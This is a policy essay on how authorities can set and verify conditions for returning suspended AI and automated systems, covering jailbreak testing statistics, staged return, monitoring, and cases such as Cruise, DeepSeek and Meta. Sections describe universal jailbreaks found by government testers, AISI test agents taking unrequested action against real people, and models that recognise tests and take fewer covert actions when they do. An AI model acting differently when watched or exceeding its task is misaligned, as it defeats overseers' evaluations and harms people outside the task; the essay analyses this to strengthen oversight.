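Someone outside the company should run the test, with the operator's engineers available to fix technical problems. The authority should get every prompt and answer. The operator needs to see the failures to fix them. The public can see the number of attempts and failures, the dates and the versions, without the report revealing a working jailbreak.

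In the United States the results mostly stay inside the government. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reports that CAISSI has stopped publishing its research and that, according to two anonymous former officials, the administration recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the administration could alter or mute findings, while others think the arrangement could bring the centre more money. Its annual budget is $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. A tester that reports privately to the government that ordered a suspension can't settle a public dispute about whether the suspension was justified.

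### What access government testers have had

Government testers have seen far more of some systems than any attacker could. In Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company describes giving both institutes:

- early versions of its classifiers, before release
- models at every level of protection, from none to full
- documents on the design of the safeguards, their known weaknesses and the content they prohibit
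- the classifiers' scores as the testers worked, so that they could see how close an attempt came

The testers found weaknesses both before and after release. One universal jailbreak led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards instead of patching only that flaw. This is the company's own account, but it is easier to believe than a claim of success because it describes the company's failures.

When testers have this much access, their success doesn't show that an ordinary attacker would succeed, but their failure to break the system is stronger evidence that it is secure than the same failure by an outsider with a normal account.

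Testers need the unprotected model to find out how much harm is possible if the safeguards fail, and the protected model to find out how often they fail. As a trusted tester, the AI Security Institute can have developers' cyber classifiers switched off to learn what a model is capable of, and it acknowledges that the public doesn't get models in that state.

This kind of access creates risks of its own. In one of AISI's cyber tests this summer, AI agents with open internet access took sustained action against real people that their task did not call for. An authority that orders a test of a dangerous model should therefore check how the tester will contain it.

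Access is also voluntary, and a third party can block it. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), citing Politico, reports that the White House asked both companies in September to keep their new models from AISI until US authorities had tested them. In a letter that month, AISI wrote that Anthropic had made clear no organisation outside the US had access to Mythos 5.1, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. In October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He cautioned that a country relying on another's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. A return condition that names one government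 tester should also name a substitute.

### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose a safeguard lets through a fraction *p* of harmful attempts, and the attempts are independent. The chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If no failures occur, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is roughly 3/*n*. So 300 trials without a failure support the claim that the failure rate is under 1%, but a claim of under 0.1% needs about 3,000.

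When there are some failures, the bound is the rate at which so few would turn up only 5% of the time.

| Trials | Failures | Observed failure rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 0% | 4.9% |
| 300 | 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 500 | 0 | 0% | 0.6% |
| 500 | 1 | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| 500 | 3 | 0.6% | 1.5% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0% | 0.1% |

An operator with three failures in 500 tests could truthfully report a rate of 0.6% against a limit of 1%, and the authority could correctly reply that the true rate may be 1.5%. The condition therefore has to state whether the limit applies to the observed rate or to the upper bound on the true rate.

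Repeated testing also makes a pass weaker evidence. A safeguard that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 300 trials without a failure. If the operator can resubmit it ten times, its chance of passing at least once rises to about 40%, even if nothing has improved. The authority can count the failures from every round, or require a larger test after each failed one.

The same calculation applies to an audit sample, in which a reviewer reads records of past use instead of attacking the system. If a fault occurs in 2% of cases, 149 randomly chosen cases give a 95% chance of including at least one example (1 − 0.98¹⁴⁹ ≈ 0.95). The 50 conversations that the regulator rechecks in the invented case would give only a 64% chance. The total number of records hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample. A reviewer who recognises only four out of five examples needs 186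 cases for the same 95% chance of spotting one, and if the fault occurs once in 1,000 cases, even a perfect reviewer needs almost 3,000.

All these figures assume independent trials, which tests rarely have. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, note that a model's responses in one setting are not fully independent and that test tasks may come in clusters. Suppose a tester writes 50 harmful requests and words each in ten ways. If the correlation between wordings of the same request is 0.5, the 500 prompts count as only 500 / (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 91 independent ones. If the model fails on none of them, the tester can then conclude only that the failure rate is below about 3%, rather than below 0.6%. Vishwarupe and colleagues recommend estimating the uncertainty by resampling whole tasks and settings.

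An attacker's attempts are not independent. If they were, a safeguard that blocks 99% of attempts would let through at least one of 100 with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. An attacker who changes the prompt after every refusal should do better than that, while one who sends the same blocked prompt 100 times will probably fail every time and may lose the account. A 99% block rate could also mean that 99 techniques never work and one always does. Anyone who knows the one that works will succeed on the first try and can pass it on.

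CNAS gives an example of how a large number of failed attacks can mislead. By January 2026, testers had not found a universal jailbreak for Anthropic's defences in over 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts. The 3/*n* rule would put the chance of success per attempt below 0.002%, but that figure means very little because the attempts were not a random sample of what attackers would try later. The following month, AISI developed a stronger method of finding jailbreaks.

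### What the correction breaks

Suppose a chatbot receives one million requests, of which 0.1% are harmful, and its safeguards block 99% of the harmful requests and 5% of the harmless ones. The safeguards block 990 harmful requests and let ten through. They also block 49,950 harmless requests, so only about one blocked request in 51 is harmful.

Raising the block rate to 99.9% would stop nine more harmful requests. Cutting the rate of false blocks to 1% would avoid blocking almost 40,000 harmless ones. Which matters more depends on the harm. For spam, avoiding the false blocks clearly matters more, while for help with a biological weapon, stopping the nine requests does. Exploit code is somewhere between the two, so the authority should choose the trade-off openly and not leave it to whoever tunes the classifier.

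Anthropic set its safeguards for Fable 5 so strictly that they blocked far more harmless requests than in any earlier launch. In August it explained that, for biology, it saw the alternative as holding the whole model back for weeks or months while it refined the classifier. A weaker model answered the blocked requests, so users lost less than they would have from outright refusals. But the loss fell mainly on people whose legitimate work looks most like misuse, such as biologists and security researchers, so an average over all users would make it look small.

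A tester can measure this damage by sending the same ordinary requests to the old and corrected versions and comparing what each one blocks. With 1,000 ordinary requests, a measured false-block rate of 5% has a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points. The tester should draw a separate sample for groups whose work is close to the forbidden subject, and the order should cap the false-block rate for those groups too.

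Anthropic published only part of what such a test would need. It gave no rate for the harmless coding requests that its June classifier blocked. Its 85% cut in August is measured across all the biology requests it had been diverting, including harmful ones. The company wrote only that it had verified that the rewritten classifier would "generally" trigger on dangerous requests.

### Why results may not carry over to use

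After the test, the operator may connect the model to new tools or let it work through long tasks by itself. The AI Security Institute says that new software for running agents and newly discovered ways around safeguards can also affect what a model does for its users. Both can appear without any change by the operator, so a duty to retest only after the operator's own changes would not cover them.

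A test of an agent also has to record every step. Sayash Kapoor, an incoming assistant professor at the University of California, Berkeley, told the Associated Press that checking only the final result can miss a huge mistake made along the way. For example, an agent may book the right flight after doing something the customer never allowed.

A red team has a few dozen people at most, while a public chatbot may face thousands of attackers who share what works. In Clymer and colleagues' example, the hypothetical developer therefore keeps attacking its own safeguards after release, using new methods from social media and black markets. They also assume that the developer can correct the system within about a month of noticing that the risk is rising, though they call that period arbitrary.

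Some models can also tell a test from real use, and may behave better in the test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models records of tests and of real use and asked which was which. Depending on the model, they rated a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation 76% to 89% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Within each company's family of closed models, the newest scored highest. The benchmark measures whether models can tell when asked, not whether they notice unprompted or act on it.

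The best evidence that a model's reasoning about being tested affects its behaviour comes from experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which Vishwarupe and colleagues describe. When researchers suppressed this reasoning, the model took more covert actions, and when they added it, the model took fewer. Vishwarupe and colleagues give a hypothetical example of a model that misbehaves in 5% of tests, under a limit of 10%, but in 25% of real cases. They also prove that an average score can't reveal such a gap, because two models with the same average can differ completely in how they behave in test-like and ordinary settings. To find the gap, the tester has to run the same tasks in both settings and compare the results.

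Other studies found a weaker or less consistent link between mentioning a test and behaving differently. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models that mentioned being in a test behaved much as they otherwise did. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites another in which the size and direction of the effect varied between models. In *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous tasks where its reasoning mentioned a possible test and in 39% of the others. But the researchers found no systematic effect on outcomes. In one episode, the model suspected a test, guessed that it was expected to pour a substance, and poured it.

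The evidence is too mixed for an authority to correct a test score by a fixed amount to allow for models behaving differently during tests. This problem is probably smaller for jailbreaks than for a model's own conduct. A classifier that screens for jailbreaks only judges text and has little scope to behave differently in a test, whereas an agent that broke into other people's computers might behave well while under examination. In at least one case, an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. An order should state in advance what follows from an inconclusive test. Otherwise the operator will treat the result as a pass and the authority will treat it as a failure.

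### Staged return

An authority that can't be sure a test is reliable can let the system return in stages. It can limit who uses the system, as Commerce did with Mythos 5, or where it operates, though limits on location suit driverless cars better than websites that people can reach through a virtual private network. It can also limit what the system does, for example by bringing back a chatbot with code-writing switched off, or require human supervision, as in Cruise's partial return.

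Two organisations have recently described stages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) sets out three: research in isolated environments, use by employees, and release to outsiders, with a safety review before a model advances. The company relies mostly on isolation and monitoring at first and more on the model's own behaviour later. The AI Security Institute (AISI) paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident with its agents. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists three changes it required of itself before resuming: tighter control of internet access, live monitoring, and a review of how it designs the tests. It then resumed most of its testing, with more security work still to do. Both organisations judge for themselves when they are ready, whereas the authority would decide in a staged return from a suspension.

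A stage only provides evidence about faults common enough to show up in it. To support a claim that the system writes exploit code in fewer than one in 10,000 conversations, the authority needs about 30,000 conversations without a case. A thousand approved users with five conversations a day would produce that many in six days. A claim of fewer than one in a million would take the same users 600 days. Somebody also has to check the conversations for exploit code.

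The early users are also unlikely to reveal a jailbreak, because approved companies have contracts and reputations to lose and little reason to attack the system. Their experience shows how often the correction blocks legitimate work and whether the monitoring works. To learn whether attackers can get around the correction, the authority needs a red team to test the same version, and to test again on the exact public settings before general release.

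For the invented chatbot, the stages could look like this:

| Stage | What the authority must see before it opens |
|---|---|
| Approved companies, all functions | The old version fails on the reported jailbreak; the corrected one has no failures on 300 unseen variants; a fresh attack fails within the agreed hours |
| General public, no code-writing | 30,000 checked conversations from the first stage without exploit code; no more than 2% of ordinary requests blocked |
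| General public, all functions | Monitoring has caught requests that the tester planted; a second fresh attack, on the public settings, fails |

Each stage should have a minimum length, because complaints and signs of misuse take time to surface. The authority also needs a deadline for its decision, like the ten working days the regulator in the invented case has to test new versions. If a stage goes badly, the system should return to the previous stage without a new suspension. An authority will use that sanction more readily than a full shutdown, because most users keep at least part of the service.

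The order of the stages affects the bargaining. If the operator's largest customers return first, it regains most of its revenue and has less reason to hurry through the remaining stages. Large, well-connected companies are also the easiest to approve, so individuals and small firms wait longest. Commerce's list for Mythos 5 similarly favoured major US institutions. An authority could instead restore a less capable version to everyone at once and hold back the most profitable function until last, if that function is also the dangerous one.

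## Monitoring the system after its return

Once the last stage begins, the authority has nothing left to approve, so it learns of a broken condition only if somebody reports it or the authority checks for itself. It has five main sources of information, and each is incomplete.

| Source | What it shows | What it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's periodic reports | Trends, totals, changes to the system | Whatever the authority didn't ask for or the operator left out | Little for the authority; staff time for the operator |
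| Mandatory incident reports | Serious failures, within days | Failures the operator doesn't notice, calls minor or describes only in part | Staff who can judge a hasty report; penalties for omissions |
| Direct access to logs | What the system did | Whatever the system didn't record or the operator has deleted | Skilled staff, secure handling, users' privacy |
| Complaints | Harm that people notice | Harm that nobody can see or trace to the system | Little to collect; more to sort and follow up |
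| Authority's own tests and inspections | Whether a fault exists on that day | Rare faults and later changes | Testers, accounts, legal powers of entry |

The operator writes both its periodic and its incident reports, so they depend on its honesty and on how well it monitors its own system. A fall in reported incidents can mean that fewer occurred or that the operator checked less. If the company in the hypothetical chatbot example reviews half as many conversations, it will find about half as many cases of exploit code, and its report will look better. The report should therefore give the number of conversations reviewed alongside the number of cases found.

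Periodic reports also contain only what the authority thought to ask for. Robotaxi companies carrying passengers in California had to count collisions, citations and every stop more than 18 inches from the kerb, but did not have to give details of cars that stood still when they should have been moving. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which authorises the passenger service, later added those details to its reporting rules.

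Incident reports can reach a regulator quickly, but the operator first decides what counts as an incident. Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system will have to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, or within 10 if somebody has died. The provider has to decide whether its system probably caused the harm, and a provider that doubts the link, or claims to, may report late or not at all.

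Logs let the authority see the record before the operator has summarised it. Reading a million conversations at five minutes each would take over 83,000 hours, so the authority needs a random sample or its own search software. Users did not expect an official to read their conversations. The authority can reduce the intrusion on their privacy by reading the logs on the operator's premises, with names removed, and taking away only the conversations that show a breach. It also needs a rule on how long the operator keeps logs. If the operator deletes them after 30 days, an inspector who comes every quarter will miss about two months of logs in every three.

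The authority's own tests are the hardest evidence for the operator to influence, as long as the tester uses ordinary accounts that the operator can't recognise. They detect common faults well, but a few hundred prompts will usually miss a rare one, and the operator can change the system the day after the test.

### What Cruise told its regulators

Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company, had a video of its worst accident and still gave its regulators an incomplete account. At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian on a crossing in San Francisco and knocked her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked hard, ran over her and stopped. It did not detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 mph.

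Another driver had caused the first impact, but the dragging was a failure of Cruise's own system. Three regulators needed to know about it: the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator; the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars; and the CPUC. Cruise spoke to all three the next day but did not describe the dragging to any of them.

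| Regulator | What Cruise told or showed it on 3 October | When it received the full video |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | A call and a written report, both without the dragging | 3 October |
| DMV | Footage that ended when the car first stopped | 13 October |
| CPUC | A phone call: the car had stopped at once and contacted remote assistance | 19 October |

During the call with NHTSA, Cruise employees tried to show a video that included the dragging, but technical trouble kept that part from playing, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. That afternoon Cruise filed the report that NHTSA requires within a day of such a crash. Cruise left the dragging out of the required written description of events before, during and after the crash. It had sent NHTSA the full video the same day, so the agency already had evidence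 of the omission when it received the report. Cruise repeated the omission in its ten-day report of 11 October and corrected it only on 3 November, according to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, the settlement the two later signed.

The California DMV learned of the second movement from another government agency, which its *Order of Suspension* (2023) does not name. That agency may have been NHTSA, which already had the footage. The DMV then had to ask Cruise for the rest of the video.

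The CPUC waited longest. *Declaration of Ashlyn Kong in Support of Order to Show Cause* (Kong, 2023) is a sworn account by the analyst who took Cruise's call. On 18 October she asked the company whether there was any more relevant information. A Cruise manager replied that a video was coming in answer to the commission's earlier data request, and again did not mention the dragging.

Cruise first described the dragging to the public in a blog post on 24 October. The post also claimed that Cruise had "proactively shared information" with all three regulators, including the full video. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023) called this misleading, since the company had withheld the facts from the commission for 15 days. The word "proactively" also overstates Cruise's disclosure to NHTSA, which states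 that it had requested the video.

Cruise had filed both early federal reports on time, so a regulator that checked only deadlines would have recorded full compliance. But the reports omitted that a Cruise car had dragged somebody for 20 feet. This came to light because officials watched the footage and agencies talked to each other. The breach was then easy to prove because the federal form asked for "post-crash" details, which clearly included the dragging.

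### The suspension and the terms for return

On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for commercial service and for testing without a driver, with immediate effect. It left the permit for testing with a safety driver in force. The CPUC's permission to carry passengers without a driver depended on the DMV permit, so Cruise lost that permission too.

The California DMV suspended Cruise because it found the cars unsafe and found that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. In its separate order on the testing permit, the DMV (2023) treated Cruise's omission as a danger in itself, because it kept the department from evaluating the cars in time. Under that reasoning, an authority can suspend a system for bad reporting even if the system is otherwise sound.

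Cruise had to stay off the road until it had shown that it had corrected "the deficiencies that caused the suspension", but the orders set no test, threshold or date. According to California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023), the department had told Cruise how to apply to get its permits back and would approve nothing until the company had met the requirements to the department's satisfaction. The reinstatement form enclosed with the order asked for little more than a signature. For testing permits, however, the rule in Justia's *California Code of Regulations* keeps a suspension in place until the DMV has "verified" the correction and lifted the suspension. The ChatGPT order did not require the regulator to verify corrections in this way.

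The DMV could have tested one of the two deficiencies before a return by putting a dummy under a car and watching whether the car moved. Candour is much harder to test in advance. Cruise could show new procedures and new managers, but the DMV would only find out whether they worked after the next accident.

Fortune (2024) reported that Cruise paused its driverless cars across the country and recalled all 950 of its cars for a software update. It dismissed nine executives and commissioned two outside reviews, described in Lincoln Daily News' *California regulator to hold hearing on GM self-driving unit Cruise*. An engineering firm found that the car had mapping errors and mistook the impact for a side collision. A law firm concluded that Cruise had not intended to mislead anyone.

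### Penalties and new reporting duties

The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) settled first. Cruise offered $75,000, and the commission asked it to explain why it should not pay $7,500 for each of the 15 days, or $112,500. Cruise raised its offer to that amount. In June 2024 the commission approved a settlement that also required Cruise to send collision reports to both the CPUC and NHTSA, according to Claims Journal (2024). The commission called $112,500 the maximum penalty, which it was under the section of state law that covers passenger carriers. But the commission's own ruling had also cited a section that allows up to $100,000 per offence and counts each day separately. If that section applied to Cruise, the penalty for 15 days could have reached $1.5 million.

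That happens to be the amount of NHTSA's penalty. The consent order of 26 September 2024 also required a corrective action plan within 60 days and quarterly meetings, with General Motors attending. Cruise had to report on four subjects:

- its operations in each zip code, with the number of cars, the miles driven and whether anybody was at the wheel
- material software updates expected to affect how the cars drive
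- traffic violations, including those it had observed without a citation
- the measures it used to judge safety, including any results that would make it shrink its operations

Cruise had to submit these reports every 90 days, and NHTSA could shorten the interval to 60. The order ran for two years, with an optional third, and bound any successor. If Cruise broke it, NHTSA could go straight to a federal court, where the company could argue only that it had paid the penalty or had substantially complied. Anthropic's promises to the Commerce Department have no comparable enforcement mechanism.

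Cruise also reviewed its earlier crash reports and added missing details to four of them, all about low-speed crashes without severe injuries. NHTSA accepted Cruise's statement that the review had been reasonable and thorough enough to find every incomplete report.

In November 2024 Cruise entered a deferred prosecution agreement, which lets a company avoid trial if it keeps certain terms, to resolve a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. Cruise accepted responsibility for the charge, which is hard to reconcile with the finding of the law firm it had hired. It paid $500,000 and had to run a safety compliance programme and report on it to prosecutors every year for three years. If Cruise broke the terms, prosecutors could revive the charge. The three penalties totalled about $2.1 million, a trivial sum for a company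 of General Motors' size and far less than Cruise lost when its permits were withdrawn.

The later duties match the earlier failures fairly closely.

| Failure in October 2023 | Later duty | What the duty left open |
|---|---|---|
| Written federal reports omitted the dragging | Action plan to make crash reports describe what the driving system did | Cruise still wrote the reports, and the consent order did not require video with each one |
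| The CPUC heard only that the car had stopped | Collision reports to the CPUC as well as NHTSA | Both agencies would still depend on the company's account |
| The car moved with a person underneath | Reports on software updates and safety measures | Cruise set its own benchmarks for expanding or shrinking |
| Cruise gave a false record to a federal investigation | Compliance programme, annual reports, threat of prosecution | A year could pass between reports |
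| The DMV saw only the first part of the video | None in the federal settlements; the DMV kept its power to refuse the permits | No standing access to footage |

The consent order did not give NHTSA direct access to the cars' logs. This matters less than it would for an authority without legal powers to inspect and demand records, which NHTSA has. But NHTSA would have to know when to use those powers, and it received the October footage because somebody had asked for it.

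### The end of the service

Cruise returned only under human supervision. It resumed testing in Arizona in 2024 with safety drivers, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*. That September it used human-driven cars to map two cities south of San Francisco and hoped to move on to supervised tests with up to five automated cars, Engadget (2024) reported. None of this required the DMV to restore the suspended permits.

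On 10 December 2024 General Motors announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi work, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. Under the order's timetable, the first operations report to NHTSA had been due on 25 November, but the first reports on software, violations and safety measures were not due until 25 December. Because the driverless service never resumed, it is unknown whether the new duties would have produced honest reports about it.

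### DeepSeek in South Korea

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission relied more on its own technical inspection. DeepSeek's chatbot had reached Korean users in January 2025 without a local representative or a privacy policy that met Korean law. The company agreed to stop new downloads from 15 February. People who already had the app could keep using it, and the website stayed open, so the commission could only advise users not to enter personal information.

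On 24 April the commission reported that DeepSeek had sent user data to companies in China and the United States without disclosing this or getting users' consent. It had also sent the text of users' prompts to Volcano Engine, a cloud company affiliated with TikTok's owner, ByteDance. DeepSeek said that it had used the service to improve security and the user interface, and that it had stopped sending the prompts on 10 April. The commission also found that users had no way to refuse the use of their prompts for training, and that DeepSeek did not check whether they were old enough to consent. DeepSeek fixed both problems during the inspection.

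The commission recommended that DeepSeek have the transferred prompts deleted, establish a legal basis for sending data abroad and publish a proper privacy policy in Korean. Downloads resumed on 28 April, four days later. Under Korean law, a company that accepts such a recommendation is treated as if it had received a corrective order. DeepSeek reportedly had 60 days to report what it had done.

Outsiders can verify only some of these conditions. Anyone with the app and the right software can see which servers it contacts, so the commission could check whether the app had stopped sending data to Volcano Engine, although DeepSeek's own servers could still pass data on. Checking whether Volcano Engine, a company in Beijing, had deleted the prompts it already held would require access to its systems, and the recommendation was not addressed to Volcano Engine. No published result of a later check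 has been found, though the commission may well have carried one out.

### Monitoring by complaint in New York

New York City's Local Law 144, which did not involve a suspension, lets employers use automated hiring tools only while they meet its conditions. The city mostly waited for complaints to find out whether employers were meeting them.

An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates in the city that it uses the tool. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), the required audit measures only unequal outcomes by race and gender. Employers can be fined up to $1,500 per violation per day. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced the law since July 2023.

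In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review that called the department's first two years of enforcement ineffective. The department had looked at the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff rechecked the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The potential problems concerned the quality of the bias audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the public posting of results.

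The 17 are potential violations, not proven ones, and some companies may account for several. Still, both sets of reviewers were looking at companies that had already published their audits, so the gap probably comes more from how they read the audits than from what information they could get. The department had written a workbook for this purpose but did not use it or consult the city's technology office. A better source of information would not have helped, because the department did so little with the one it had.

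The complaint process worked less well. The Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 hotline posing as complainants, and 75% of their calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. The department received very few complaints and had not looked into why.

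Misrouted calls explain only part of that. Rejected candidates can complain only if they know that software took part in the decision, and they learn this mainly from a notice that the employer is supposed to send. If the employer skips the notice, the people most likely to complain probably won't know they have a reason to. The 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published audits, so the sample left out employers that had published nothing. Gerchick et al. (2025) searched for every public audit up to November 2024 and found them for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Some of the rest may use tools that the law doesn't cover, since it applies only to software that largely decides the outcome, but an outsider can't tell which companies these are.

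The department told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources kept it to a mainly complaint-driven approach. The point about resources is fair, but the lack of evidence carries little weight because the department rarely looked for violations and its phone line lost most of the test complaints. The department agreed to adopt ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better routing of complaints and demonstrations of the tools. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

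Complaints are an even weaker source of evidence about jailbreaks, because an attacker who gets exploit code has no reason to complain. They would work better for detecting a classifier that blocks legitimate work, since the users it blocks notice at once.

### Combining the sources

For the hypothetical chatbot, the regulator could start by testing the company's monitoring. Suppose a tester uses ordinary accounts to plant 20 requests for exploit code in a month, and the company flags 14, which suggests that it catches roughly 70% of such attempts. If the company also flags 35 real attempts, the true number is probably nearer 50 (35 / 0.7). With only 20 planted requests, this is a rough figure, and the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 40 to 77. The estimate also assumes that the planted requests are about as easy to spot as real ones.

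Planted requests can show whether the operator notices a problem, but not whether it reports everything it notices. By NHTSA's account, Cruise knew about the dragging when it filed its reports. The order should therefore require the operator to attach the unedited log or recording to every incident report and send the same file to every authority involved. Under that rule, the DMV and the CPUC would have had the footage on 3 October. Someone still has to compare the file with the written account, so the order should also let the authority ask for a named employee who can explain any difference.

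Planting and tracing 20 requests might take the regulator five hours a month, on top of the four it already spends rechecking conversations. A full inspection takes far more time, so the regulator should save it for when its sources conflict, such as when complaints rise while reported incidents fall, or when a recording shows something missing from the report.

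## Auditing compliance independently

A regulator that can spare only nine hours a month for the hypothetical chatbot cannot inspect it often. It can instead require the operator to pay an outside auditor to compare the system and its records with stated criteria and give a formal opinion. This moves most of the cost to the operator, but the regulator then also has to worry about the auditor's independence, because auditors have reasons to please whoever hires them.

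### Appointing the auditor

An operator that picks its auditor alone can replace one that reports too many problems, and auditors know this. To prevent this, the authority can veto the operator's choice, choose from a list or draw a name by lot. If the authority chooses alone, the operator is likely to call any unfavorable report biased, so orders often let the operator propose an auditor for the authority to approve.

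The operator nearly always pays for the audit in the end, but it matters more whether it pays the auditor directly and who sets the fee. A fee that is too low leads to a superficial audit, and an auditor that hopes to sell the operator other services may be lenient. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to pay for yearly audits. It bars fees that depend on the result, and it bars audit firms that sold the platform related services in the previous twelve months.

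What an auditor can find depends on what they can access. They can use documents to confirm that the company wrote a rule, an ordinary account or programming interface to test whether the system follows it today, and logs to see what the system did to other people over several months. With access to the model and its safeguards, they can also confirm that the version under test is the one users get, and see what happens if a classifier fails. Government testers have had this kind of access to some models, but an auditor will get it only if the order requires it.

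A public report lets outsiders criticise the auditor's method, which should make the auditor more careful. However, the operator may share less if the findings will be published. A reasonable compromise is to publish a summary and send the full report to the authority.

The auditor usually contracts with the operator, so by default it owes its duties, including confidentiality, to the operator. An order can change that by requiring the auditor to send its report to the authority and the operator at the same time, answer the authority's questions without the operator present, and report serious findings at once.

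### Meta's housing advertisements

A US settlement with Meta, the owner of Facebook, shows how these choices work when the auditor has a number to check. In June 2022 the Justice Department sued Meta, alleging that its housing advertisements discriminated by race, sex and other characteristics in violation of the Fair Housing Act. The two sides settled the same day. Meta denied wrongdoing and paid $115,054, then the maximum penalty, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc. (S.D.N.Y.)*.

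Meta's settlement over housing ads resembled a conditional return, although Facebook's advertising system was never suspended. For the term of the settlement, Meta gave up Special Ad Audience for housing, a tool that let advertisers reach people who resembled their existing customers. It also agreed to correct its delivery algorithms, which determine which residents see an ad even when a landlord aims it at a whole city. Meta's replacement, the Variance Reduction System (VRS), was meant to bring the mix of people who see a housing ad closer to the mix of people who could have seen it.

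Neither side knew in June how large a reduction was feasible, so the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) left the targets open and gave the parties until 16 December to agree on them. If they failed, the agreement would lapse at the end of the year and both sides would return to their earlier legal positions. Meta had a strong reason to offer serious targets, since it would otherwise face the lawsuit again. After a short extension, the parties told the court on 9 January 2023 that they had agreed on targets.

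The measure works on impressions, meaning single displays of an ad. For each ad, Meta compares the groups' shares of potential impressions, *p*, with their shares of actual impressions, *e*. The variance is half the sum of the differences:

Variance = ½ × Σ |*p* − *e*|

Suppose men account for 600 potential impressions and women for 400, or 60% and 40%. If the ad goes 52% to men and 48% to women, each share differs by 8 percentage points. The variance is half the sum of these differences, or 8%, meaning that 8% of the impressions would have to move from women to men to match the eligible audience. The ad would meet a limit of 10% but exceed a limit of 5%. Meta does the same calculation for race and ethnicity with four groups.

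Coverage is the percentage of ads whose variance stays within a given limit. If 850 of 1,000 ads have a variance of 5% or less, coverage at the 5% limit is 85%. The Justice Department's (2023) letter to the court set coverage targets that rose in three steps, at the end of April, August and December 2023. The December targets applied until the agreement ended. The table gives the April and December targets for ads with more than 1,000 impressions, along with the results the outside reviewer confirmed.

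| Group and variance limit | Target for April 2023 | Result, January–April 2023 | Target from December 2023 | Result, May–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 82.6% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% | 73.2% | 81.6% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race or ethnicity, 10% | 72.2% | 77.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race or ethnicity, 5% | 54.3% | 56.7% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

A second set of targets, slightly lower, covered all housing ads with at least 300 impressions. Meta met those too.

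### What the reviewer could see

The reviewer was the consulting firm Guidehouse. Meta proposed it and the department consented. If they had disagreed, the court would have chosen the reviewer. The agreement excluded any firm that either side had already used in the case, and candidates had to disclose other work for either side in the past five years. Meta paid the fees.

Meta had to give the reviewer whatever was "necessary to verify compliance" with the targets. If the two disagreed about what was necessary, they had ten business days to settle it. The Justice Department and Meta then had another twenty, and after that the court would decide. The reviewer could show information that Meta marked as confidential only to the department. No clause required publication of the reviewer's reports, but the department put them on its website.

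Enforcement was slow. If Meta missed its targets in one four-month period, it had to explain why and describe its remedy. The department could use the agreement's dispute procedure only after two missed periods in a row, and that procedure required at least 60 days of talks before the department could go to court. A shortfall could therefore last about ten months before it reached a judge.

Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023), the first of five published reports, recalculated every coverage figure and found no difference from Meta's, to a tenth of a percentage point. The fifth report, Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), again found no difference. These matches show only that Meta did the final arithmetic correctly, because Guidehouse had no data on individual users or impressions, so it started from totals that Meta had compiled for each ad. If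 Meta had counted the impressions wrongly, both calculations would have contained the same mistake.

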